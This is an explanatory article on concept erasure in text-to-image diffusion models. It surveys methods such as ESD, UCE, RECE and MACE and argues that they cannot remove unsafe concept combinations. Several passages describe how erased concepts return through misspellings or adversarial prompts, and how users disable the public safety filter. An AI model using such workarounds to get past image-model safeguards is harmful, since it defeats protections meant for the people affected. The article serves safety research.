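# Why erasing single concepts or image-text pairs misses unsafe combinations

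## What does it mean to erase a concept from a model?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for changing a trained image model so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing but can still depict everything else. Interest has grown since 2023, after text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion became free to download. The usual targets are nudity, violence, copyrighted characters and the styles of named painters. Researchers call each of these a concept, meaning an object, attribute, action or style that a model can depict or recognise, usually named by a word or short phrase.

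An image can be unacceptable even when each concept in it is acceptable on its own. An image generator may draw a child, a glass of wine, or people drinking, but it should not draw a child drinking wine. A list of forbidden concepts should not include "child", "drinking" or "wine", because forbidding any one of them would also block acceptable images, such as birthday parties or restaurant scenes. The problem is the concept combination, meaning two or more concepts that appear together in one image or input.

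Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026) start from this example in *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*. They claim that many unsafe behaviours depend on how two objects interact, but that existing methods often target isolated concepts or image-text pairs, and so can damage harmless uses of the same objects and relations. They want a model to unlearn a child drinking wine but keep an adult drinking wine and a child standing next to a bottle. Whether their claim holds depends on what the existing methods change, which depends on how an image generator turns a sentence into a picture.

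### From a sentence to a picture

Much of the research on erasure has used Stable Diffusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the model's three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A denoising network generates the latent for a new image.

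Training that network is simple to describe. Take an image with its caption, compress the image, and add random noise to the latent. A timestep $t$ sets how much. The network receives the noisy latent, the timestep and the encoded caption, and has to predict the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, minimise

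$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $c$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network with its weights $\theta$. This is just the average squared gap between the true noise and the predicted noise. Nothing in it mentions children or wine. Whatever the network has learned about either, it learned because that made noise easier to predict, and no label in the weights marks where the knowledge went.

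To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise that remains, and the program removes some of it. After 25 to 1,000 steps, the autoencoder turns the last latent into a picture.

The prompt has its effect through layers called cross-attention. In each of them, every region of the unfinished image supplies a query vector $Q$, and every word supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$:

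$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each region fits each word ($d$, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a reasonable range). The softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one, and the region receives a sum of the words' values, weighted accordingly. A region where a glass is forming will give much of its weight to "wine". The matrices that produce keys and values from words are a tempting place to edit because a small change there alters how a word affects the picture.

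The cross-attention layers do not hold everything the model knows about a concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar car images generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, through which regions of the image influence one another, contributed with or without the word. A concept can therefore appear in an image even if the prompt doesn't name it. The prompt "child drinking wine" poses a related problem, because it has a key and a value for each word but no separate key or value for underage drinking.

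Newer generators have no separate cross-attention layers. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from the U-Net, the type of network Stable Diffusion uses, to transformers. Flux, one widely used transformer, processes text and image in two streams before fusing them, and the more recent Z-Image puts both into a single sequence with shared weights. Z-Image's self-attention still links words to regions of the image. When Jiang and colleagues set the attention to a word to zero, the object disappeared from the image, but a misspelling such as "Eiffle" brought the Eiffel Tower back. When they applied older erasure methods directly to the shared weights, the output became noise. Findings from 2023 and 2024 about which layers to edit therefore come largely from an architecture that the newest models no longer use.

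One more piece of machinery matters, because several erasure methods reuse it. At each step the generator makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt moves the image, and a scale $\alpha$ above 1 moves it further than the network's own prediction would. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an earlier safety method, safe latent diffusion, that applies guidance in reverse. It subtracts a term for unsafe content at each step, which steers the image away from that content without changing the weights.

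Early and late steps determine different features of the image. Near the start, the latent is almost all noise and could become any of a great many finished images, so the network's best guess is close to their average, which is a blur. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) gives this explanation for why fine structure only appears late. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) also describes large-scale features emerging before details. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) examined what happens when noise is added to an image and the model then removes it. Past a characteristic amount of noise, the class of the resulting image changes abruptly, while some small features of the original remain. The model very likely settles early whether a child and a wine glass appear in the same scene, and adds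 the reflection on the glass late.

### Generators, encoders and models that answer questions

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a model with a different job. OpenAI released it in 2021. CLIP pairs a text encoder with an image encoder, and both produce vectors in one shared space, where the cosine of the angle between a text vector $\mathbf{t}$ and an image vector $\mathbf{i}$ measures how well they match:

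$$\cos(\theta) = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{i}}{|\mathbf{t}||\mathbf{i}|}$$

CLIP's contrastive training objective rewards high similarity between each image in a batch and its own caption, and low similarity between that image and the other captions. People use CLIP to search for, classify, and moderate images, but it does not generate them. Researchers also use the similarity, called the CLIP score, to check whether a generated image fits its prompt.

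Vision-language models are a third kind. They take an image and a text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and answer in words.

"Erasing" child-drinking-wine means something different for each kind of model. A generator should stop producing the picture. In an encoder, the similarity between such pictures and the sentence that describes them should fall. A vision-language model would have to stop describing the scene or answering questions about it, and it is not obvious that this makes anybody safer. The benefit is also unclear for encoders. Anilkumar and colleagues argue for removing unsafe associations from encoders because they often sit upstream of safety filters. But one could draw the opposite conclusion, since a filter that can no longer recognise a child drinking wine cannot block the image. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues,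 2024) makes the same point about Spiderman, whom an output filter must be able to identify before it can block images of him. Results for one kind of model also need to be tested again on others. Anilkumar and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments on CLIP, which is an encoder, although their paper's title refers to multimodal language models.

### Why deleting the data is not enough

Concept erasure is related to an older idea, machine unlearning, which developed around the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection law. That right raises the question of what should happen to a model already trained on data that someone demands a company delete. Bogen and colleagues define unlearning, in this original sense, as the targeted removal of the effect of training data from a trained model. In practice, a developer usually works with a forget set, the examples whose effect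 should be removed, and a retain set, the examples on which the model should behave as before. The benchmark, which researchers call the gold standard, is a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

That definition works for one person's medical records but not well for a concept, because nobody can identify everything in the forget set. Gandikota and colleagues note that a model may have learned the look of nudity, or a painter's style, from a large and unknown part of its training data.

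Finding every relevant image would not be enough to erase a concept either, because generators can compose things absent from their training data. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Superman. A model that has unlearned "Superman" may still produce someone who looks just like him by combining a man, blue tights and a red cape. The paper reports no experiment on this example. The nearest real case is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Bogen and colleagues show that its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable image of him. The parallel is imperfect because the training data did include personal photographs of the mouse from places like Disney World, so the model did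 not have to compose him from separate parts.

The difficulty is worse for images of children drinking wine. Such photographs are presumably a tiny part of any training set, and a developer could delete them all. But the model would still have seen children drinking milk and adults drinking wine, so even training from scratch, the gold standard, could produce a model that easily generates the unwanted combination. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem in chemistry. One can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary school curriculum, and removing the whole curriculum would clearly be too much.

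So concept erasure targets an ability and does not address the data. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, add that it assumes concepts are at least partly disentangled, meaning that they occupy separable regions of the model's internal representations, so an editor can suppress one and leave its neighbours intact. This is plausible for Van Gogh's style but much less so for a combination, because its parts are concepts the editor wants to keep.

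The word "erase" also leaves unclear what counts as success. Kim and Qi define the goal by output, so that a prompt that includes the erased concept should not yield an image typical of it. A model can meet that standard and still be able to draw the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates avoidance, where the model avoids drawing a concept that it still could, from removal, where it has lost the ability. Gandikota and colleagues had claimed in 2023 that their method removes concepts permanently, even against users who have the model's weights. The 2025 study, which Gandikota co-wrote, found traces of the erased concepts and classed that method as avoidance. Avoidance may be good enough for a product that has to refuse ordinary requests, but it offers much less protection against a determined user.

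### Why edit the weights at all?

A filter would be simpler, and the first version of Stable Diffusion came with one that blocked images that looked sexually explicit. But the code and weights were public, so anyone could easily switch it off, as Gandikota and colleagues observe. Steering at generation time has the same weakness, since a user who runs the program can leave out the subtraction. Filters also misclassify images and leave the model's internal knowledge unchanged, which *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives as a reason to edit the model itself. These weaknesses matter most for open models. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can keep its filter out of users' reach. Bogen and colleagues note that an open-weight model cannot implement such guardrails on its own, so whoever deploys it has to add them.

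The thorough alternative is to clean the training data and train again. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers did this by filtering out explicit images, and they spent 150,000 GPU-hours on the new model. Gandikota and colleagues then ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark for inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of a little under half. Users also complained that image quality had suffered. Gandikota and colleagues' own method fine-tuned the existing model in 1,000 small training steps, and anyone who copies the resulting weights also copies the erasure.

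## How do existing methods erase one concept?

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which they described as removing "a single concept" from a trained generator. It needs only the concept's name. Later methods change different parts of the model and also use other inputs, such as sample images, a harmless replacement or a list of neighbouring concepts to protect. Their target is still nearly always one word or short phrase, or a list of them.

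### Reversing the guidance

Suppose an editor wants a model that can't draw wine. ESD uses two copies of the generator: a frozen one with the original weights $\theta^*$, and a second one whose weights $\theta$ will change. The goal is a statement about probabilities:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $c$ is the word "wine" and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The denominator is large for images that fit the word, so those images become rare. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a whole image, but logarithms and Bayes' rule turn the fraction into quantities that the network already supplies. Bayes' rule replaces $\log P(c \mid x)$ with $\log P(x \mid c) - \log P(x)$ plus a constant, and the gradient of each remaining term corresponds to a noise prediction with or without the prompt. The result is the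 noise that the second copy should learn to predict for "wine":

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_{\varnothing} - \eta\,\left[\epsilon^*_{c} - \epsilon^*_{\varnothing}\right]$$

Here $\epsilon^*_{c}$ and $\epsilon^*_{\varnothing}$ are the frozen copy's noise predictions with and without the word "wine", for the same partly denoised image $x_t$ at timestep $t$. The bracketed term also appears in classifier-free guidance, but ESD trains the network to subtract it instead of adding it.

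In each training step, the program uses the second copy to produce a half-finished image for the prompt "wine". It runs the frozen copy on that image twice, with and without the word, and combines the two predictions into the target. Then it adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the target and the second copy's prediction. Training requires no photographs of wine, because the target comes from what the original model already learned about wine. A larger $\eta$ erases more but also degrades other objects more. Gandikota and colleagues removed 83% of nudity cases with $\eta = 1$ and 92% with $\eta = 10$.

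The editor also has to choose which weights to train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the words in the prompt. This suits artists' styles, because it removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers and works even when the prompt doesn't mention the concept, which makes it better for erasing nudity.

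Both versions did well on the targets they were built for. In a user study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Genuine works by similar artists averaged 3.16. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, and ESD-x lowered that average to 1.12. On the benchmark where the original model had produced 796 images with exposed body parts, ESD-u produced 134. Across ten classes of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images on average, down from 78.2% before erasure.

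Churches were an exception, falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edited model sometimes drew the building without its crosses, just as it drew parachutes without their ribs. ESD seems to remove the features that most distinguish a concept's name from an empty prompt, which may not be the features that define the concept. This is a reason for caution about longer targets. An editor could enter "child drinking wine" as $c$ in the formula, but the bracket would then contain everything the phrase adds to an empty prompt, including the child.

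ESD remains a standard point of comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x with 200 iterations per step, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies the same loss to flow-matching models, a newer family of generators. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes two methods built on ESD, Receler and AdvUnlearn, that add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a set of retained concepts. Receler also trains against adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring the erased concept back.

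### Choosing what to draw instead

ESD pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what should replace it. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concept Ablation, in which the person editing the model chooses the replacement. The method redirects the target to an anchor concept, which is harmless and either broader than the target or similar to it. For example, it redirects Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, to a cat, and a Van Gogh to a painting. Someone erasing wine might choose "a drink" as the anchor.

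The training data come from the model itself. For Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts that contain the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them, and then inserted "Grumpy" into the prompts. Training brings the prediction for the altered prompt close to the prediction for the original one:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, a, t)\right] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert\,\right]$$

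Here $a$ is the anchor prompt, $c$ is the target prompt, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the timestep. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed and changes only the target's. The more general aim is to make the distribution of images for "Grumpy Cat" match the distribution for "cat". Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. Each denoising step is a normal distribution with a fixed variance, so the divergence reduces to the distance between two noise predictions.

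Pairing the prompt "Grumpy Cat" with pictures of random cats and training on those false pairs in the usual way took longer to work. A cruder approach trained the model to predict noise as badly as possible for the target, which gradually turned its output into noise and damaged related concepts. The final method adds ordinary training on the anchor prompts, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise damage the model's images of cats in general. Erasing "child drinking wine" could similarly damage its images of children, drinking and wine.

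Concept Ablation takes about five minutes per concept. The editor can restrict its changes to the cross-attention layers or the text embedding, or leave it unrestricted. When it changed only the embedding, prompts with small spelling mistakes could still produce the erased concept. Even after the better versions erased "Van Gogh", the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting until the researchers erased that phrase too.

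To erase several concepts, Kumari and colleagues (2023) merge the training sets and train for longer. They target a combination of concepts in only one example, in an appendix, where they redirect children with weapons to children alone. To protect each concept, they add terms to the objective for ordinary training on images of that concept by itself.

In *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write ESD and Concept Ablation in the same form. Both train the prediction for a forgotten concept to match a chosen target prediction. The target is the reversed guidance in ESD and the prediction for the anchor in Concept Ablation. A third method, safe self-distillation, uses the prediction for an empty prompt. Each method gives the one concept the editor names a single replacement.

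### Turning down the attention to a word

In Forget-Me-Not there is no target prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, go straight to the attention maps, which record how much weight each region of the image gives to each word. The editor supplies a prompt that contains the concept, the position of the concept's word in it, and a few reference images. The program adds noise to a reference image, runs the generator on it, collects the attention maps from the cross-attention layers and minimises

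$$L = \sum_{a \in A_t} \left\lVert a^{[n]} \right\rVert^2$$

where $A_t$ is the set of maps at timestep $t$ and $a^{[n]}$ is the part of a map that belongs to the word at position $n$. As the sum shrinks, no region of the picture draws much on "wine" any more, and what appears there instead is left to chance. The procedure needs as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. If a concept has no good name, the editor can first run textual inversion, a technique that finds an artificial word vector to match a handful of images.

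Fast erasure can be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues used several methods to erase Van Gogh's style, and a classifier still recognised it in 50% of the images after 20 steps of Forget-Me-Not, compared with 32% for ESD and none for Concept Ablation.

Zhang and colleagues define a concept unusually broadly, to include relations between objects, poses and behaviour, so a child drinking wine counts as a concept. But their benchmark for the method covers only identities, objects and styles, not relations. The loss is also awkward for relations because it works on words at given positions. An editor would have to choose whether to suppress "child", "drinking" or "wine", each of which also appears in harmless prompts.

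### Solving for the new weights

Closed-form editing computes the new weights directly instead of training the model step by step, as the previous methods do. This is possible because cross-attention multiplies a word's vector $c$ by two matrices to get its key, $W_k c$, and its value, $W_v c$. Finding new matrices is therefore enough to change what the word contributes.

TIME, an early method of this kind, was designed to change a model's default assumptions, not to make it safer. For example, it can make "a pack of roses" produce blue roses even though the prompt doesn't mention blue. The user gives a source prompt and a destination prompt, and TIME finds a matrix that maps the source's word vectors to the keys and values the destination prompt produced before the edit. A penalty limits the overall change to the matrix, but it treats all words alike, so an edit that makes doctors female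 might also make teachers female.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace that blunt penalty with a list of things to keep. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve, and solves

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

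The first sum erases concepts by mapping each one to a destination that the editor chooses. For concept $c_i$, $v_i^*$ is the old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$'s output for that destination. An artist's name might be mapped to "art", and "nudity" to an empty prompt. The second sum penalises any change in the output for concepts on the preserve list. If "wine" is in $E$ with the destination "juice", and "bread" is in $P$, the new matrix should give "wine" the old output for "juice" and keep the output for "bread" the same.

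This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line through points. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with the solution

$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The second factor must be invertible. Later versions ensure this by adding a small penalty on the total change, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains. The edit takes less than a minute. In one test with 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some names and put the others on the preserve list. With 100 names erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.06 and image quality collapsed.

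An editor could also enter a phrase, in which case UCE aligns the phrase's last token (a word or piece of a word) with the last token of the destination. An edit to "child drinking wine" would therefore target the vector for "wine" in that phrase. The text encoder mixes some information about the other words into this vector, so it isn't quite the same as the vector for "wine" alone. It would take an experiment to find out whether the difference is large enough for the edit to leave other images of wine unaffected.

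An erasure can also be incomplete for a single word. UCE redirects the known vector for "nudity", but another vector may produce the same keys and values under the new matrix as "nudity" did under the old one. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, solve for that vector. Their method, RECE, minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert_2^2$$

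over $c'$, where $i$ runs over the key and value matrices and the last term keeps $c'$ small to limit the side effects of erasing it. Then RECE erases $c'$ with UCE's formula, looks for the next such vector and repeats. All of this takes about three seconds. A nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The repetition makes the erasure of each listed concept more thorough but adds no way to say when a concept is acceptable.

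*MACE* addresses a different weakness, which is that a text encoder's vector for each word absorbs information from the words around it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. Their method therefore begins with a closed-form edit that changes the keys and values of the surrounding words to what they would be if a generic term replaced the target, such as "sky" for "airplane". Next, for each target, the program generates eight images, marks where the object appears, and trains a LoRA module to lower the attention to the target's name in those regions. A LoRA module is a product of two thin matrices that the program adds to an existing weight matrix. Finally, another closed-form step merges the modules for up to 100 concepts. Kim and Qi describe SPM, a related but even lighter method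 whose one-dimensional adapters can move from one diffusion model to another.

MACE mostly trains its modules on timesteps late in the generation process, because images of people who share a name also share the early steps. A portrait of any Clinton begins as the blurred outline of a face, so changing the early steps to remove Bill Clinton could damage other Clintons as well. Training on late steps makes sense for faces, but it may be the wrong choice for a child with a wine glass, because the model probably determines early which objects appear together.

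### Selecting weights, or leaving them alone

One can also ask which individual weights matter before changing any of them. SalUn, another method from 2023, does this with a saliency mask. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, give its rule in roughly this form:

$$M = \mathbb{1}\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|\nabla_\theta\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon\right)\right| > \gamma\,\right]$$

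The gradient measures how strongly each weight affects the error in predicting noise for images of the concept. The program sums the gradient's size for each weight over $n$ examples and builds a mask, marking the weight 1 if its total exceeds the threshold $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning then changes only the weights marked 1 and replaces the unsafe content with a harmless alternative, much as Concept Ablation does. The mask limits which weights change, but the content removed still depends on $c$.

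Mansi and colleagues object that SalUn computes the mask only once, at the start, although the relevant weights change with every training step. They also think prediction error is a poor guide to where the model stores a concept. When they updated a SalUn-style mask throughout training, it still needed more than five times as many steps as their own mask, which uses the CLIP score. The comparison deserves some caution because they developed the competing method.

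Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. The best-known example is *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which addresses the problem that Stable Diffusion can produce inappropriate images even for prompts that don't ask for them. At each generation step, it subtracts a term for unsafe content, which comes from a text description of what to avoid. When Gandikota and colleagues compared it with ESD, they replaced the original safety concepts with an artist's name.

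SAFREE intervenes earlier, before the prompt reaches the denoising network. Mansi and colleagues describe it as projecting the prompt's embedding away from unsafe directions. In the simplest case, with a single unsafe direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, a projection of this kind turns a word vector $\mathbf{e}$ into

$$\mathbf{e}' = \mathbf{e} - (\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

and $\mathbf{e}'$ no longer has any component along $\mathbf{u}$. Steering is easy to reverse, which can be an advantage for a company that wants to adjust its policy. But according to Mansi and colleagues it slows generation considerably and reacts sharply to its settings. For the present purpose there is a more basic difficulty. If $\mathbf{u}$ stands for wine, the projection removes it from an adult's glass too.

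### Why a list of concepts is not a combination

UCE, RECE and MACE all handle more than one concept, but entering "child", "drinking" and "wine" together would not make an editor erase only underage drinking. Each term in UCE's first sum shrinks when one concept moves to its destination, whatever happens to the others. With all three words in $E$, the ideal solution is therefore a model that draws no children, no drinking and no wine.

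In set notation, let $I_{\text{child}}$ be the images that show a child, and so on for the other two. A multi-concept method removes the union

$$I_{\text{child}} \cup I_{\text{drinking}} \cup I_{\text{wine}}$$

whereas the unwanted images lie within the intersection

$$I_{\text{child}} \cap I_{\text{drinking}} \cap I_{\text{wine}}$$

and don't even fill it, because the person drinking the wine may be the child's mother. Adding more words to the list makes the union larger. The intersection gets smaller with every condition one adds.

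The last stage of MACE works the same way. It fits one matrix to reproduce, for each target phrase, the output of the module trained on that phrase, minimizing the sum of the errors over all targets. Lu and colleagues also explicitly require a concept to disappear whatever the wording of the prompt and whatever context it appears in, which they call generality. This works well for erasing a celebrity's face, but it prevents an editor from removing wine from an image of a child with a glass while keeping it at a dinner party.

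SepME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, separates the targets most strictly. It looks for a separate change to the weights, $\Delta\theta_i$, for each concept. Training continues until what the edited model predicts for the concept no longer correlates with what the original predicted. Each change must also leave the other concepts on the list as they were. Since keys and values are products of word vectors and matrices, the method can enforce this exactly by choosing $\Delta\theta_i$ so that its product with every other listed concept's vectors is zero. To erase concepts $j$ and $k$, the editor uses the weights

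$$\theta + \Delta\theta_j + \Delta\theta_k$$

and can later take out one term to restore a style, for example if the model's owner acquires the rights to it. This is a neat solution to a licensing problem. If "child" and "wine" are both on the list, the change for "wine" does take "child" into account, but only to leave the model's response to that word as it was. Nothing in the objective makes the erasure of wine depend on whether the prompt also mentions a child, and a combination would need exactly that.

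Recent work still uses lists of concepts. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes closed-form editing in terms of a set of edited concepts and a set of preserved ones. *Empty SPACE* adds a set of guide concepts to replace the erased ones and makes the edited matrix sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. The word "compositional" can be misleading. *MOSAIC* (2026) has "Compositional Multi-Concept Erasure" in its title, but the two older methods it adapts for comparison, MACE and EraseAnything, start with one module per target concept. For EraseAnything, *MOSAIC* then averages the modules.

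### Describing the target in more detail

A name describes a concept only partially, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for removing a specific target without considering related concepts. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 use more information than the name. Co-Erasing and TICoE use reference images as well as text. *A Concept is More Than a Word*, which introduces diversified unlearning, uses varied prompts instead of a name alone. GrOCE represents concepts and their connections as a graph.

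These additions make the description richer, but it still describes one concept. Prompts that put wine at weddings, picnics and restaurants should help an editor erase wine in more settings, but wine should remain in those settings. Reference images have more potential because a photograph can show a child, a glass and the act of drinking together. But these photographs don't show that each part is acceptable by itself. For that, an editor would need contrasting examples, such as children with milk and adults with wine, and a rule to keep them unchanged.

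GrOCE's graph is the closest in form to representing combinations, since its edges connect concepts and an edge could in principle link "child" to "wine". But GrOCE uses the graph to help decide which neighbouring concepts to erase with the target and which to keep. This makes it more precise about what to erase along with "wine", but the erasure still doesn't depend on who is drinking.

### How many methods claim to handle combinations?

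Mansi and colleagues compare 22 earlier methods with their own, TRuST, in a table that has separate columns for multiple concepts (a union) and concept combinations (an intersection). They mark TRuST and two of the earlier methods, Moderator and CoGFD, as able to handle combinations. ESD, Concept Ablation, MACE, SalUn and Safe Latent Diffusion get a cross for combinations, although ESD and MACE get a tick for multiple concepts.

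The classification is the paper's own, and some entries are open to dispute. Concept Ablation gets a cross in both columns, although Kumari and colleagues had reported models with several concepts erased and, in their appendix, one erased combination. Moderator gets a tick for combinations and a cross for conditional concepts, but the paper's text cites it for conditional associations and names only CoGFD for combinations. A tick shows that a method can take a combination as its target, but not how well the erasure works.

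## Why is an unsafe combination different from an unsafe concept?

Take two kinds of people, children and adults, and two drinks, wine and juice. Pairing each person with each drink gives four scenes of someone drinking, and only one of them is unsafe:

| | Wine | Juice |
|---|---|---|
| **Child** | unsafe | acceptable |
| **Adult** | acceptable | acceptable |

Suppose a model can generate images of a child or an adult drinking wine or juice, and only the child drinking wine is unsafe. Erasing "wine" also removes the adult drinking wine, and erasing "child" also removes the child drinking juice. Erasing both concepts leaves only the adult drinking juice. Single-concept erasure therefore can't remove the unsafe combination without also removing safe ones.

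If a developer wants no nudity in any setting, every cell in the nudity column is unsafe, so deleting the column removes nothing acceptable. In general, erasing a concept removes all the acceptable cells in its row or column. Single-concept methods are therefore unsuitable for "wine" and better suited to targets with almost no acceptable cells.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give a formal definition of an unsafe combination:

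$$(\forall v_i \in V,\; F(v_i) = 1) \;\land\; F(G(V)) = 0$$

Here $V$ is a set of concepts, $G$ is the image generator, and $F$ is an ideal judge of safety that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Each concept is safe alone, but the picture generated from all of them is not. The second half of the formula applies $F$ to the picture, not the words. A prompt that mentions a child and some wine doesn't specify whether the child drinks it, so the same set $V$ can give a safe picture on one run and an unsafe one on the next.

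Bigger grids make single-concept erasure more wasteful. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a large grid of harmless images in *UnlearnCanvas*. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 objects, such as dogs, horses and towers, and used a commercial image service to redraw every photograph in 60 artistic styles. They evaluated 50 of the styles and kept 10 in reserve, which leaves 1,000 combinations of object and style. They require a model that unlearns one combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, to still draw dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style.

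Erasing the object "dog" to block dogs in Van Gogh's style removes 50 of the 1,000 combinations, 49 of them harmless. Erasing Van Gogh's style removes 20, 19 of them harmless. Erasing both removes 69, 68 of them harmless. These counts follow from the shape of the grid and are not experimental results, but an experiment came close to them. After Zhang and colleagues used UCE, the closed-form editor, to try to erase single combinations, a classifier recognised the right content in only 4.53% of images with the same style and another object, and in 5.72% of images with the same object in another style.

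Counting cells is a crude way to measure the damage, because people request some cells more often than others. An adult drinking wine and a horse in the style of a mosaic each count as one cell, but people probably request the first far more often. Counting cells could therefore greatly underestimate the loss from erasing "wine".

### Conjunctions, crossed patterns and relations

Harmless parts can be unsafe together in at least three ways, and they differ in how hard they are to isolate.

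In the grid above, unsafety is a conjunction, because a scene is unsafe only if it has both a child and wine. If a detector gives one point for a child and one for wine, the four scenes score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 1.5 flags only the unsafe one. For a combination of $k$ concepts, any threshold between $k-1$ and $k$ works. A filter that can recognise the individual concepts therefore needs very little more to recognise their conjunction.

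The threshold is essential, and an edit to a model may have no equivalent of it. Suppose an edit changes each scene by an amount $f$, which is the sum of a part for the person and a part for the drink. Then

$$f(\text{child, wine}) = f(\text{child, juice}) + f(\text{adult, wine}) - f(\text{adult, juice})$$

whatever the parts are. If the edit leaves the three harmless scenes unchanged, every term on the right is zero, so the unsafe scene doesn't change either. An edit whose effects simply add up can't single out one cell, even for a conjunction that a very simple detector could handle.

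In a crossed pattern, two diagonal cells are unsafe and the other two are fine. Imagine two dinner guests, one allergic to nuts and the other to milk. Nuts are dangerous for the first guest and milk for the second, but each could safely eat what the other can't. Some harmful memes have this structure too, with a caption that is harmless on one picture and hurtful on another, while a second caption does the reverse. Now even a threshold doesn't help. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the guests, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the scores of the foods, then

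$$(s_1 + t_1) + (s_2 + t_2) = (s_1 + t_2) + (s_2 + t_1)$$

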